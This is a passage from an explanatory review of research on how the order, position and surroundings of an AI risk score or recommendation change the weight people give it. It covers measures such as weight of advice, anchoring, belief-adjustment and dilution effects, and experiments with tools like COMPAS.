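# How the order, placement and surroundings of an AI output change the weight people give it

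## How the weight given to an AI output is measured

Courts, hospitals, lenders and many other institutions now show a person an algorithm's estimate and let that person decide. This estimate, called an AI output here, may be a recommendation, a label, a written summary or a risk score, which is a number or category that gives the estimated chance of an outcome such as rearrest or disease. An AI output's effect on a decision depends on its content. It can also depend on when and how the person sees it, an influence that researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and law have tried to measure.

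Suppose a pretrial officer opens a defendant's file. The first page shows a risk score that puts the chance of rearrest at 70%. The following pages list the charge, the criminal record, and the defendant's job and address. After reading everything, the officer estimates the chance at 55%. If the score had been on the last page, the officer might have given a different estimate from the same information. The estimate might also have been different if the score had appeared in a list with ten other facts, some of them irrelevant to rearrest.

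The designer of a file that includes an AI score controls four things: when the score appears relative to the other evidence, its position on the page or screen, its form (a percentage, a category such as "high", a colour or a sentence), and what appears beside it. On paper, timing and position often change together, but a screen can show two items at the same moment, one in a large box and the other in a corner. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, list the timing of the assistance and the amount of information that comes with it among the design choices whose effects researchers still need to work out.

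To measure how much the score influenced the officer's 55, a researcher needs the answer the officer would have given without the score, or some substitute for it. The officer might have answered 40 without it, in which case the score raised the answer, or might have answered 55 anyway.

### The judge-advisor design

The direct method is to ask for that answer first. In the judge-advisor design a person (the judge) gives an estimate, sees advice, and then gives a final estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley and its usual measure, the weight of advice, to Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

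weight of advice = (final − first) / (AI − first)

If the officer first writes 40, then sees an AI score of 70 and settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15/30 = 0.5. The officer moved halfway to the AI's score. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effects from 17,296 people who received advice from other people or from algorithms. The mean weight given to the advice was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true mean may be somewhat lower, since there were signs that studies with small weights had gone unpublished. Whether 0.39 is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person receiving the advice.

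The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. An officer who moves from 68 to 72 after seeing a score of 70 gets a weight of 2. An officer who moves away from the score, from 40 to 31, gets −0.3. Researchers commonly clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that counting every move away from the advice as zero guarantees a positive average, which biases the result toward finding that people take advice. The formula also works only for numerical estimates.

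An average weight can also fail to describe how anyone uses advice. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who keeps their first answer on 70% of trials and adopts the advice on the other 30%. This person's mean weight is 0.3, though they never average the two answers. Soll and Larrick had found a mixture of strategies in earlier data, with peaks at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. When Love and colleagues had 89 people make a long series of judgments about the proportion of blue and orange dots, each with a machine's recommendation, averaging was the most common strategy. The mixture evidently varies with the task, so a study that reports only the mean leaves out something that matters to designers, because occasional wholesale adoption and steady mild adjustment call for different remedies.

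Asking people for a first answer can also change how much weight they give the advice that follows. Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier influences a later judgment more than its information justifies, and a person's own first estimate can have this effect. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among the reasons people discount advice, because they stay too close to the number they have already written. An officer who had to write 40 before seeing the score may therefore give the score less weight than an officer who wrote nothing.

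Repeated advice also biases the measured weight. In the experiment behind *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants who received the algorithm's advice on every case learned to imitate its past predictions in their first answers, before the new advice appeared. Suppose an officer who would once have answered 40 now answers 50 out of habit, sees advice of 70, and ends at 60. The measured weight is 10/20, or 0.5, but with a first answer of 40 it would be 20/30, or 0.67.

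### Types of display

The judge-advisor design depends on showing the AI output in one particular way. There are at least five ways to show it, and only some record the person's first judgment.

| Display | Order of events | First judgment on record? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | AI output, case, decision | No |
| Simultaneous (some papers call it concurrent) | AI output and case together, decision | No |
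| Judgment-first | Case, recorded judgment, AI output, final decision | Yes |
| On-demand | Case, AI output if the person asks for it, decision | Only if the designer adds that step |
| Conditional | Case, recorded judgment, AI output if it disagrees, final decision | Yes |

Research has concentrated on experiments in which people make their own judgment before seeing the AI output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty used this design, and only four showed the AI output at the same time as the case (some used both). Neither design matches the situation of the pretrial officer who sees a score on page one.

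The last two displays in the table complicate measurement differently. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people could request an AI prediction about whether two photographs showed the same face. They requested it on about 27% of trials, and agreed with it more often than when it appeared by default. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily show that asking makes people more trusting, since they chose which trials to ask about and probably chose the ones they found hard.

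*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used a conditional display, which showed advice only when it differed from the participant's answer. This design was chosen because nobody in a pre-study with ten students had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Participants knew the rule, however, so they could still infer that the AI agreed when no advice appeared.

### Measuring influence without a first estimate

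The weight-of-advice formula can't be applied to an AI-first display. Both its numerator and its denominator require an estimate made before seeing the AI output, and the officer never made one. Asking afterwards what the officer would have thought doesn't solve this, because the officer has already seen the score.

One way to avoid this is to collect the unaided estimate in a separate session. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction available. However, people's estimates vary between sessions even when they ignore the AI. The team measured reliance by dividing the distance between the first and second estimates by that distance plus the distance remaining to the AI's prediction. This ratio is always between 0 and 1, but it ignores whether the estimate moved towards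 or away from the prediction, so any random change counts as reliance. For example, a pathologist might estimate 40% in the first session and ignore an AI prediction of 70% in the second. If their second estimate happens to be 45%, they score 5/(5 + 25), or about 0.17. If it happens to be 35%, they still score 5/(5 + 35), or 0.125.

The team therefore also fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicted the assisted estimate from the unaided estimate and the AI's number, and found that the AI's number carried nearly as much weight as the pathologists' own. The authors acknowledge that regression has a weakness too. When a person and an AI work from the same evidence, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate the influence of each.

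The more general substitute is to randomise the value that people see. Suppose one group of officers reads a file with a score of 60 and another group reads the same file with a score of 80. The first group answers 52 on average and the second answers 60. Raising the score by 20 points raised the average answer by 8, so the influence is 8/20 = 0.4. Because the officers were assigned to the groups at random, the gap must come from the score, apart from chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups grow.

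This ratio is closely related to the anchoring index that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that values near zero on that index indicate no anchoring and positive values indicate a pull toward the number. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) recounts the classic demonstration of anchoring, in which experimenters rigged a wheel of fortune to stop only at 10 or 65 and asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result. People who saw the higher number then gave higher estimates.

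Any pull from a number on a wheel is an error because the number carries no information, but a risk score does carry information, and an officer who moves toward a good one is behaving sensibly. An influence of 0.4 is therefore not in itself a bias. To find the part that comes from sequence alone, the experimenter has to separately randomise the score's value and its place in the file. If the influence were 0.4 with the score on the first page and 0.25 with the same score on the last, the difference of 0.15 would be an order effect, meaning a difference in the final judgment caused only by the sequence in which people saw the same information. Weight of advice cannot be used for this comparison because it is undefined when the score is on the first page.

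The randomised measure also has drawbacks. It describes groups and cannot show which officers the score swayed. Officers might follow a score of 80 but dismiss one of 99 as absurd, and the single slope obtained from two displayed values would not show this. The most serious drawback is that some participants have to see outputs that the system did not produce. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) showed participants student data and an AI prediction together. On eight trials where the AI had been right, it flipped the displayed prediction so that anyone who relied on it would do worse. This is acceptable in a laboratory but hardly acceptable when defendants are awaiting a real decision.

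### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions have no midpoint, such as whether to recommend release or detention, so researchers count how often people follow the AI output. Agreement is the share of final decisions that match it. Switching is the share of cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI and then changed to its answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates switching as a share of initial disagreements only. Over-reliance means following an AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one when it is right.

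Agreement is the easiest of these to collect, since it needs neither a first judgment nor the correct answer. It is also the least informative. Imagine three officers who each decide the same 100 cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20:

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 0 | 16 | 20 |
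| Agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 68 | 60 |

Officers A, B and C agree with the AI equally often. Officer A makes no mistakes, officer B follows the AI regardless of the quality of its output, and officer C would have done better by accepting every AI output.

Agreement also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer as the AI anyway. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that agreement rose from 80% with one AI adviser to 85% with five, while none of their other reliance measures changed significantly. They concluded that reliance had not increased. They were right not to treat agreement as evidence of reliance, but their conclusion is a little strong for groups of fewer than 30 people. Switching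 rose from 33% to 40%, which could be chance or a modest real effect. Switching and weight of advice isolate a change of mind, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes both as descriptions of how much people rely on AI, which leaves open whether they should.

Over-reliance has more than one definition. Under the broad definition above, an officer who would have made the same mistake unaided counts as over-relying. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first decision was right, the AI was wrong, and the person changed their decision. This narrower definition comes closer to measuring harm caused by the AI, but it requires a judgment made before the person sees the AI's output. Studies also use different denominators. If an officer gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 7 of 100 cases, and the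 AI was wrong in 20, the rate is 7% of all cases or 35% of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all assisted assessments. Rates from different studies can be compared only after checking which definition and denominator each study uses.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and an officer 60%, and nothing in the files shows which cases the AI will get wrong. The officer's best policy is always to follow the AI. But the usual measure would count the officer as over-relying each time the AI was wrong.

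Under one proposal, reliance is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and it is excessive only when it exceeds the rate of an ideally rational person with the same information. The proposal divides the remaining loss into a part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and a part caused by following it in the wrong cases. This helps designers because a warning that makes people more sceptical in general might correct how often they follow the AI without improving their choice of when to follow it. The method requires a known correct answer and an independent human judgment for every case, which an experiment can supply but a working court usually cannot. Simpler counts of over-reliance and under-reliance therefore remain in common use, and a fall in the first means little unless the second is also checked.

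### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can predict the direction of an effect and supply a standard to measure against, but it cannot establish how large the effect is in actual people. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, for example, the standard is the rational decision-maker's expected score, which no participant can beat on average.

Laboratory experiments assign participants to displays at random, so researchers can attribute differences in the weight people give an AI output to the display. Their weakness is that their conditions differ from those of the actual work. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Participants in experiments with professionals have the relevant skill and habits, but the samples are generally small, and the participants still know that their decisions won't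 affect a real patient or defendant.

Field studies cover real decisions with real stakes, but they rarely record what the official would have decided without the AI output. Even a randomised trial in a court may not show what full deployment would do. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges whose response to a risk score depends on how many of their cases have one. If judges do behave this way, a trial that puts scores in half of the files will give a wrong estimate of the effect of putting them in all.

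## What theories of judgment predict

### The ideal weight

Whether a person gives an AI output too much or too little weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. Suppose neither a pretrial officer nor an AI tends to guess too high or too low, but the officer's estimates typically miss by 20 points and the AI's by 10. (Strictly, these are the standard deviations of their errors.) The weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

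ideal weight = (P² − rPA) / (P² + A² − 2rPA)

Here P is the person's error spread, A is the AI's, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

If the errors are unrelated, the formula gives the AI a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. An officer who used that weight would typically miss by about 8.9 points, slightly less than the AI alone, because some of the errors cancel. An officer who weighted the two estimates equally would miss by 11.2, more than if they had copied the AI. At 0.39, the mean weight in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the typical miss is 12.8, which is well short of the ideal but much better than the 20 points of an officer who ignores the AI.

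The errors of officers and risk tools are probably correlated, since both rely on much of the same criminal record. If r is 0.5, the formula gives the AI a weight of (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or 1.0. The officer's error is then the AI's error plus some further error, so giving the officer's estimate any weight can only make the result worse. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, which *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) lists among the known problems in how people use AI input. An officer who neglects the correlation here would give the AI a weight of only 0.8. If the spreads were reversed, with the AI less accurate than the officer, the AI's ideal weight would be 0, but the same neglect would give it 0.2.

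The right weight on an AI output rises with the AI's accuracy, so moving towards a good output is not in itself a bias. For an officer with a spread of 20 whose errors are independent of the AI's, the ideal weight on the AI is 0.2 when the AI's spread is 40, 0.5 when it is 20, and 0.94 when it is 5.

Officers rarely know these numbers. Someone with only a rough idea of an AI's accuracy does best to assume that it is closer to average than it seems, which gives poor systems too much weight and good ones too little. Bailey and colleagues found a modest gap between advisers described as poor and those described as good, which fits this pattern, though descriptions are only a proxy for accuracy.

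People also learn slowly how accurate an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy in each task. Participants revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over may be reasonable when the same system does both tasks, but it means the weight people give an AI output depends partly on which of the AI's other outputs they have already seen.

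Probability theory also gives a benchmark for order. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number that reflects its strength. Suppose an officer starts at even odds, the AI score multiplies the odds by 4, and the rest of the file halves them. The officer ends at odds of 2 to 1, a 67% chance, whichever came first. Biswas and colleagues note that independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same belief in any order. An order effect departs from this benchmark, at least for an officer who reads the whole file.

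### Anchoring

Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune, has replicated unusually well. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) reports that a large replication effort found effects two to three times larger than the original ones, and cites anchoring among estate agents, car dealers, doctors and experienced judges. Psychologists agree much less about why anchoring happens, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of an AI score.

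Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are given and move away from it, but they stop too soon, at the first answer that seems acceptable. An officer who would have said 50 without a score might see a score of 70, work downwards and settle at 60. If this is right, a score should have most influence when the officer sees it before forming any estimate, and that influence should weaken with more time or effort.

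Another explanation is that the number changes how people read the evidence. A high number brings to mind information that fits a high answer, so an officer who has just seen a 70 notices the earlier arrests and overlooks the steady job. Imhoff and Nickolaus think that anchoring in a real court would have to work this way, because German judges take notes and have both sides' sentencing demands in front of them until they decide. This account also predicts that a score on the first page will have more influence than one on the last page, which the officer sees after doing most of the reading. But extra time wouldn't necessarily help, because an officer could spend it finding more support for the 70.

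Anchoring may also depend on whether people are asked to evaluate the anchor. In the classic procedure, they first say whether the true value is above or below the anchor and then give an estimate, so they may be trying to stay consistent with their first answer. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 2005 experiment by Englich in which anchoring could disappear when participants didn't have to evaluate the number. Having to click "agree" or "disagree" beside a risk score resembles the classic procedure, so it should affect an officer more than simply finding the score printed in the file.

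People may also move towards a number because they think it is informative. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 2015 experiment in which a prosecutor's sentencing demand had an effect but a clearly irrelevant number did not. Moving for this reason may be rational, and researchers still dispute whether following AI advice is anchoring at all. If officers used the score only as information, its influence would rise with its accuracy and would not depend on its position.

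### Updating beliefs one item at a time

Anchoring experiments usually present one number, while a case file presents a series of facts. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in its full form in 1992, extends the idea of a starting point to the whole series. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people anchor on their current position and adjust it according to how strongly the new item supports or contradicts it. The result becomes the starting point for the next item. When each item is a number on the same scale as the answer, the model can take this form:

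new belief = old belief + step × (new item − old belief)

The step is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the person moves. Suppose an officer starts at 50, the AI score is 80, and the rest of the file alone would suggest 30.

| Size of the steps | AI score first | AI score last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.4 | 50 → 62 → 49.2 | 50 → 42 → 57.2 |
| 0.4, then 0.2 | 50 → 62 → 55.6 | 50 → 42 → 49.6 |

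When both steps are 0.4, the officer ends 8 points higher if the score comes last. This is recency, in which the latest item counts for more because each step reduces the weight of earlier items. The first item has a weight of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, while the last keeps its 0.4. But if the officer's attention drops and the later step falls to 0.2, the weights become 0.32 and 0.2, and the officer ends 6 points higher when the score comes first, which is primacy. The order effect vanishes when the later step is about 0.29, so a fairly small loss of attention is enough to reverse it.

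Hogarth and Einhorn use a different version for items that people treat as counting either for or against a claim. In this version, the stronger the current belief, the more an unfavourable item lowers it and the less a favourable item raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect. Suppose a favourable item closes half of the gap to 100 and an unfavourable item removes half of the current belief. Starting from 50, the favourable item raises the belief to 75 and the unfavourable item then lowers it to 37.5. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5.

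When all the items point the same way, this version predicts no order effect. If one favourable item closes half of the remaining gap to 100 and another closes a fifth, a belief that starts at 50 reaches 80 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out this prediction for auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in. The version for numbers predicts an order effect even when the items agree. Suppose each item moves the officer's estimate 40% of the way towards its own value. Starting from 50, a score of 80 and other evidence worth 60 bring the estimate to 61.2 if the score comes first and 64.4 if it comes last. A percentage may therefore be more sensitive to its position than a plain "high risk" label that agrees with the rest of the file.

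In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the order effect also depends on when people answer. If they state a belief after every item, the model predicts recency for short sequences of mixed evidence. If they answer only at the end and the items are simple, it predicts primacy, because people form an impression from the first item and adjust it once for everything else. When the material is too complex to hold in mind, people update as they go even unprompted, so the model again predicts recency. In long sequences, attention falls, which makes primacy more likely. A court file is complex and sometimes long, and its reader answers only at the end, so the model gives no single prediction for a score on page one.

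Experiments have supported the prediction about mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The recency persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. Experience did not remove order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned to classify aircraft as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, with feedback on every trial. The results of three experiments generally matched the model.

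Theories of judgment make conflicting predictions about the judgment-first display, in which people record their own answer before seeing the AI output. The belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect when people answer after each step, so the AI output, which comes last, should gain weight. If people anchor on the answer they recorded, the AI output should lose weight. Both processes could operate in the same person, so a small difference between displays might be the result of two large effects that nearly cancel.

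### Two competing numbers

An officer who reads an AI score may find a rival number in the same file, such as a colleague's estimate. Judges have long received competing numbers, because prosecution and defence each propose a sentence. In Germany the prosecution speaks first, and some scholars have argued that its demand anchors the judge and puts the defence at a disadvantage. They assumed that the first number has more influence, an effect called primacy, and an unpublished manuscript had reported higher sentences when the prosecution went first. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the assumption in a preregistered experiment, publishing their predictions and analysis plan beforehand.

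The experimenters gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file in which the defendant had killed a man with a glass bottle after seeing him kiss the defendant's partner. The file contained police and medical reports, witness statements, the defendant's record, the relevant law and both closing speeches. They varied the two sentencing demands and their order. The first demand was on the front of a sheet and the second was on the back, so students could not see both at once. Each student then chose a sentence.

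| Prosecution and defence demands (months) | Average of the two | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 and 75 | 90 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 and 75 | 114 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 and 27 | 90 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentence, and their order made almost no difference. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the mean sentence rose by 13.4 months if the prosecution came first and by 14.7 if it came last, an influence of 0.28 or 0.31 months per extra month demanded. The defence's influence was 0.35 if it came first and 0.38 if it came last. Both differences favour recency but are well within chance. Judging from the means and spreads, the experiment could have missed an overall order effect of up to about four or five months in either direction, but probably not a much larger one.

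Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the high number and others the low one, rather than each compromising between the two. Demands of 153 and 27 average 90, as do demands of 105 and 75, so compromises would have produced about the same spread of sentences for both pairs. Instead, the standard deviation was larger for the more extreme pair, rising from 14 months to 31 with the prosecution first and from 21 to 28 with the defence first. An AI score that conflicts with a human recommendation might likewise make decisions vary more between officials without changing the average.

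The students could turn back to the earlier demand, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this choice by pointing out that judges can do the same with their notes. That is a good defence for paper files and screens that keep everything in view, but not for a system that shows a score and then removes it. The sentences were also hypothetical, and a party's demand differs from an AI score because everyone knows the party wants a particular outcome.

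### Dilution

A file may also contain facts that have nothing to do with the question. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported in 1981 that such facts weaken the effect of relevant ones, which they called the dilution effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes an example from their work, in which people who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about the student's grades. When people also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

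Tetlock and Boettger repeated this test with 160 undergraduates and added a second task, in which participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Before the experiment, at least 80% of a separate group had rated each irrelevant fact as having no predictive value. Some participants believed their answers were confidential, while others were made accountable by being told to expect a taped interview in which they would explain their answers. The table gives the average distance between the predictions and the neutral answer, which was a grade of 3.0 in the first task and the middle of an 11-point scale in the second.

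| Task and group | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Grades, confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Child abuse, confidential | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the effect of the relevant ones by roughly 40% in the confidential groups and about 80% in the accountable groups. Accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others when the additional facts gave further reasons for the same conclusion, so accountability did not simply make people cautious. They seem to have tried harder to use every fact they were given. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and would therefore get worse grades. Each average in the table comes from only 20 people, so the percentages are rough. The larger reduction under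 accountability is still a concern for courts and hospitals, where officials usually have to justify their decisions.

The simplest explanation is that people average what they see. Suppose an officer has a baseline of 50 with a weight of 1 and sees an AI score of 80 with a weight of 2. The average is (50 + 160)/3, or 70. The officer then learns the defendant's favourite sport and the colour of his car. If the officer treats each as worth 50 with a weight of 0.5, the average becomes (50 + 160 + 25 + 25)/4, or 65. The average falls even if the officer doesn't believe that either fact lowers the risk, because any weight above zero reduces the AI score's share of the total weight, here from two-thirds to a half.

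Averaging also implies that a weak supporting fact can lower a judgment. If the officer adds a fact worth 60 with a weight of 1 to the original two values, the answer falls from 70 to 67.5, even though the fact points towards higher risk. A designer who puts several minor reasons beside a strong score might therefore weaken the score's effect.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley gave a different explanation, based on resemblance. Someone who studies for three hours a week closely matches the common image of a student with poor grades, and details about tennis and houseplants weaken the match. If so, the effect should depend on which irrelevant facts appear. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that it does, because irrelevant facts that were typical of the category could strengthen the prediction. A "high risk" score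 might therefore gain influence when it appears next to details that fit an officer's stereotype of an offender, even if those details predict nothing. Simple averaging with neutral values cannot explain such a gain.

Another explanation is conversational, and Tetlock and Boettger set it out as a possible defence of their participants. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a participant given a list of facts can reasonably assume that the experimenter chose them for a purpose. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* tested this explanation with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant facts diluted the judgments as usual, but the dilution disappeared when the experimenters cast doubt on the assumption that the facts were relevant.

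Conversational cues probably don't fully explain dilution. *The dilution effect* used witness testimony in a legal setting designed to minimise those cues, and dilution still occurred. The remedy depends on the explanation. If people assume that someone chose the facts on the screen, a note saying that software copied them in automatically might restore the AI output's weight. If people instead average whatever they see, the note would do little and the designer would have to remove the facts.

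It is less certain that the diluted judgment is the mistaken one. The student in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment was fictional and had no real grades, so the results show that predictions became milder but not whether they became worse. People might equally have been too extreme when they had only the study hours. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual interpretation by asking people to state the strength of simple visual evidence as a ratio, so that each answer can be compared with the correct value as well as with the other answers. Tetlock and Boettger point out that dilution appears to be a clear error in laboratory tasks with a known correct answer, such as drawing marbles from a bag. For an AI score, the standard is again the ideal weight. Dilution does harm if officers were giving a good score about the right weight, and may help if they were giving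 a poor score too much.

The dilution effect also appears in judgments of moral character. In four studies with 2,535 people, McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant details made good people seem less good and bad people less bad. The result was more robust for bad people. Irrelevant details in a defendant's file could therefore weaken an officer's moral impression of the defendant as well as an estimate of risk.

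Findings differ on how irrelevant facts affect confidence. *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020), a review of research relevant to hiring, reports that irrelevant information makes people more confident but no more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger's student participants became less confident when they saw irrelevant facts. The difference may come from the setting, because recruiters often search for information themselves and trust their intuition about it, while the students received a fixed list. If the hiring pattern also applies to AI-assisted work, an official who gives an AI score less weight when irrelevant facts surround it may feel surer of the result.

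### Advice that changes what people look at next

Anchoring, belief adjustment and dilution all concern how people combine evidence they have already seen. An official with an AI score can also decide whether to seek more evidence by opening the next page, ordering a test or making a phone call. Chen and colleagues model this choice mathematically, with a decision-maker who receives AI advice, can spend time or effort getting more information, and then acts. She interprets the advice correctly and has no biases. She seeks more information only while its expected benefit to her outweighs the time or effort it takes. Chen and colleagues judge the result only by the quality of the final decision, because organisations often evaluate decisions without observing the effort behind them.

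In one of their examples, a clinician must decide whether to treat each patient. Of her patients, 30% are low-risk and benefit slightly from treatment (+1), 60% have a condition that treatment makes worse (−3), and 10% are severe cases that benefit greatly (+3). Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without AI, she investigates before deciding, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average.

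Now she receives an AI output that flags every severe case and nobody else. She treats the flagged patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per patient overall. Among those without a flag, a third would benefit slightly and two-thirds would be harmed, so treating everyone would be a mistake. The gain from finding the low-risk patients is too small to justify the effort of investigating, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 on average, 17.6% less than without the AI, even though the AI made no errors. She is better off once her saved effort is counted, but the low-risk patients her tests would have found go untreated. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown, because the advice makes her confident enough to stop investigating.

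They also describe attention dilution, which has a different cause from the dilution effect. Advice that makes a routine category seem more likely can draw a reviewer's attention to that category and away from distinctions with higher stakes. In their example, a triage system sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine one. A signal that makes the routine category more likely reduces the value of the final decisions by about 0.6%. The loss is small, and the example shows only that such harm is possible, not how common it is.

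In the same model, Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never lowers the expected quality of a rational person's decisions when only two states of the world matter, such as whether or not a defendant will be rearrested. Harm requires at least three states, so the guarantee does not cover a pretrial officer who must distinguish violent rearrest, minor rearrest, a missed court date and no trouble. A more accurate AI would not necessarily prevent the harm. Whenever harmful advice is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

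Order can therefore matter even to someone with no biases. A rational officer who reads the whole file reaches the same belief wherever the score appears, but one who can stop early may not, because a score on the first page can make the remaining pages seem not worth reading. A score on the last page comes after the reading is done, though an officer who expects it might read less carefully. Weight of advice would not detect this problem, since the officer could give the score the right weight for the evidence they had read. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of deployed systems log follow-up tests, record reviews and searches as well as final decisions.

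## Experiments on showing the AI output before, with or after a person's own judgment

Theories of judgment don't settle whether an AI output gains or loses weight when people record their own judgment before seeing it. Several teams have tested this on lay people, mostly recruited online, by varying when the output appeared. Others kept the timing fixed and varied the output's content. None of the experiments below showed the output before the case, so they are only indirect evidence about a pretrial officer who sees a risk score on the first page, before reading the case.

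### Raising and lowering a risk score

In 2019 Vaccaro and Waldo reported two experiments with COMPAS, a tool that some US states use to predict reoffending when making bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Participants read 40 short profiles of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They gave each person a risk score and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years.

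The first experiment divided 225 people into three equal groups. Those who saw only the profiles predicted correctly 54.2% of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, and those who saw the score with a caution about possible racial bias were right 53.5% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, but seeing its score did not make people more accurate.

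In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each COMPAS score by 3 points for one group and raised it by 3 for another, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants in the low group gave an average score of 3.88 and those in the high group 5.96, a gap of 2.08. The displayed scores differed between the groups by 6 points in the middle of the scale and by as little as 3 at the top. The influence of the displayed score, measured as the gap in participants' scores divided by the gap in displayed scores, must therefore have been between 0.35 and 0.69. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated this ratio for each defendant and reported an average of 0.57.

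The score could influence people this much without changing their accuracy because influence was measured as movement along a scale and accuracy from yes-or-no predictions. Someone who raises a defendant's rating from 6 to 7 has moved partway toward the score but may still make the same prediction.

Vaccaro and Waldo called the effect anchoring, which is a stronger claim than their design supports. Participants had reason to think the score was informative, so following it was not necessarily a bias. And because the score always appeared together with the profile, the experiment can't show whether order matters.

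### The same score with or after a first judgment

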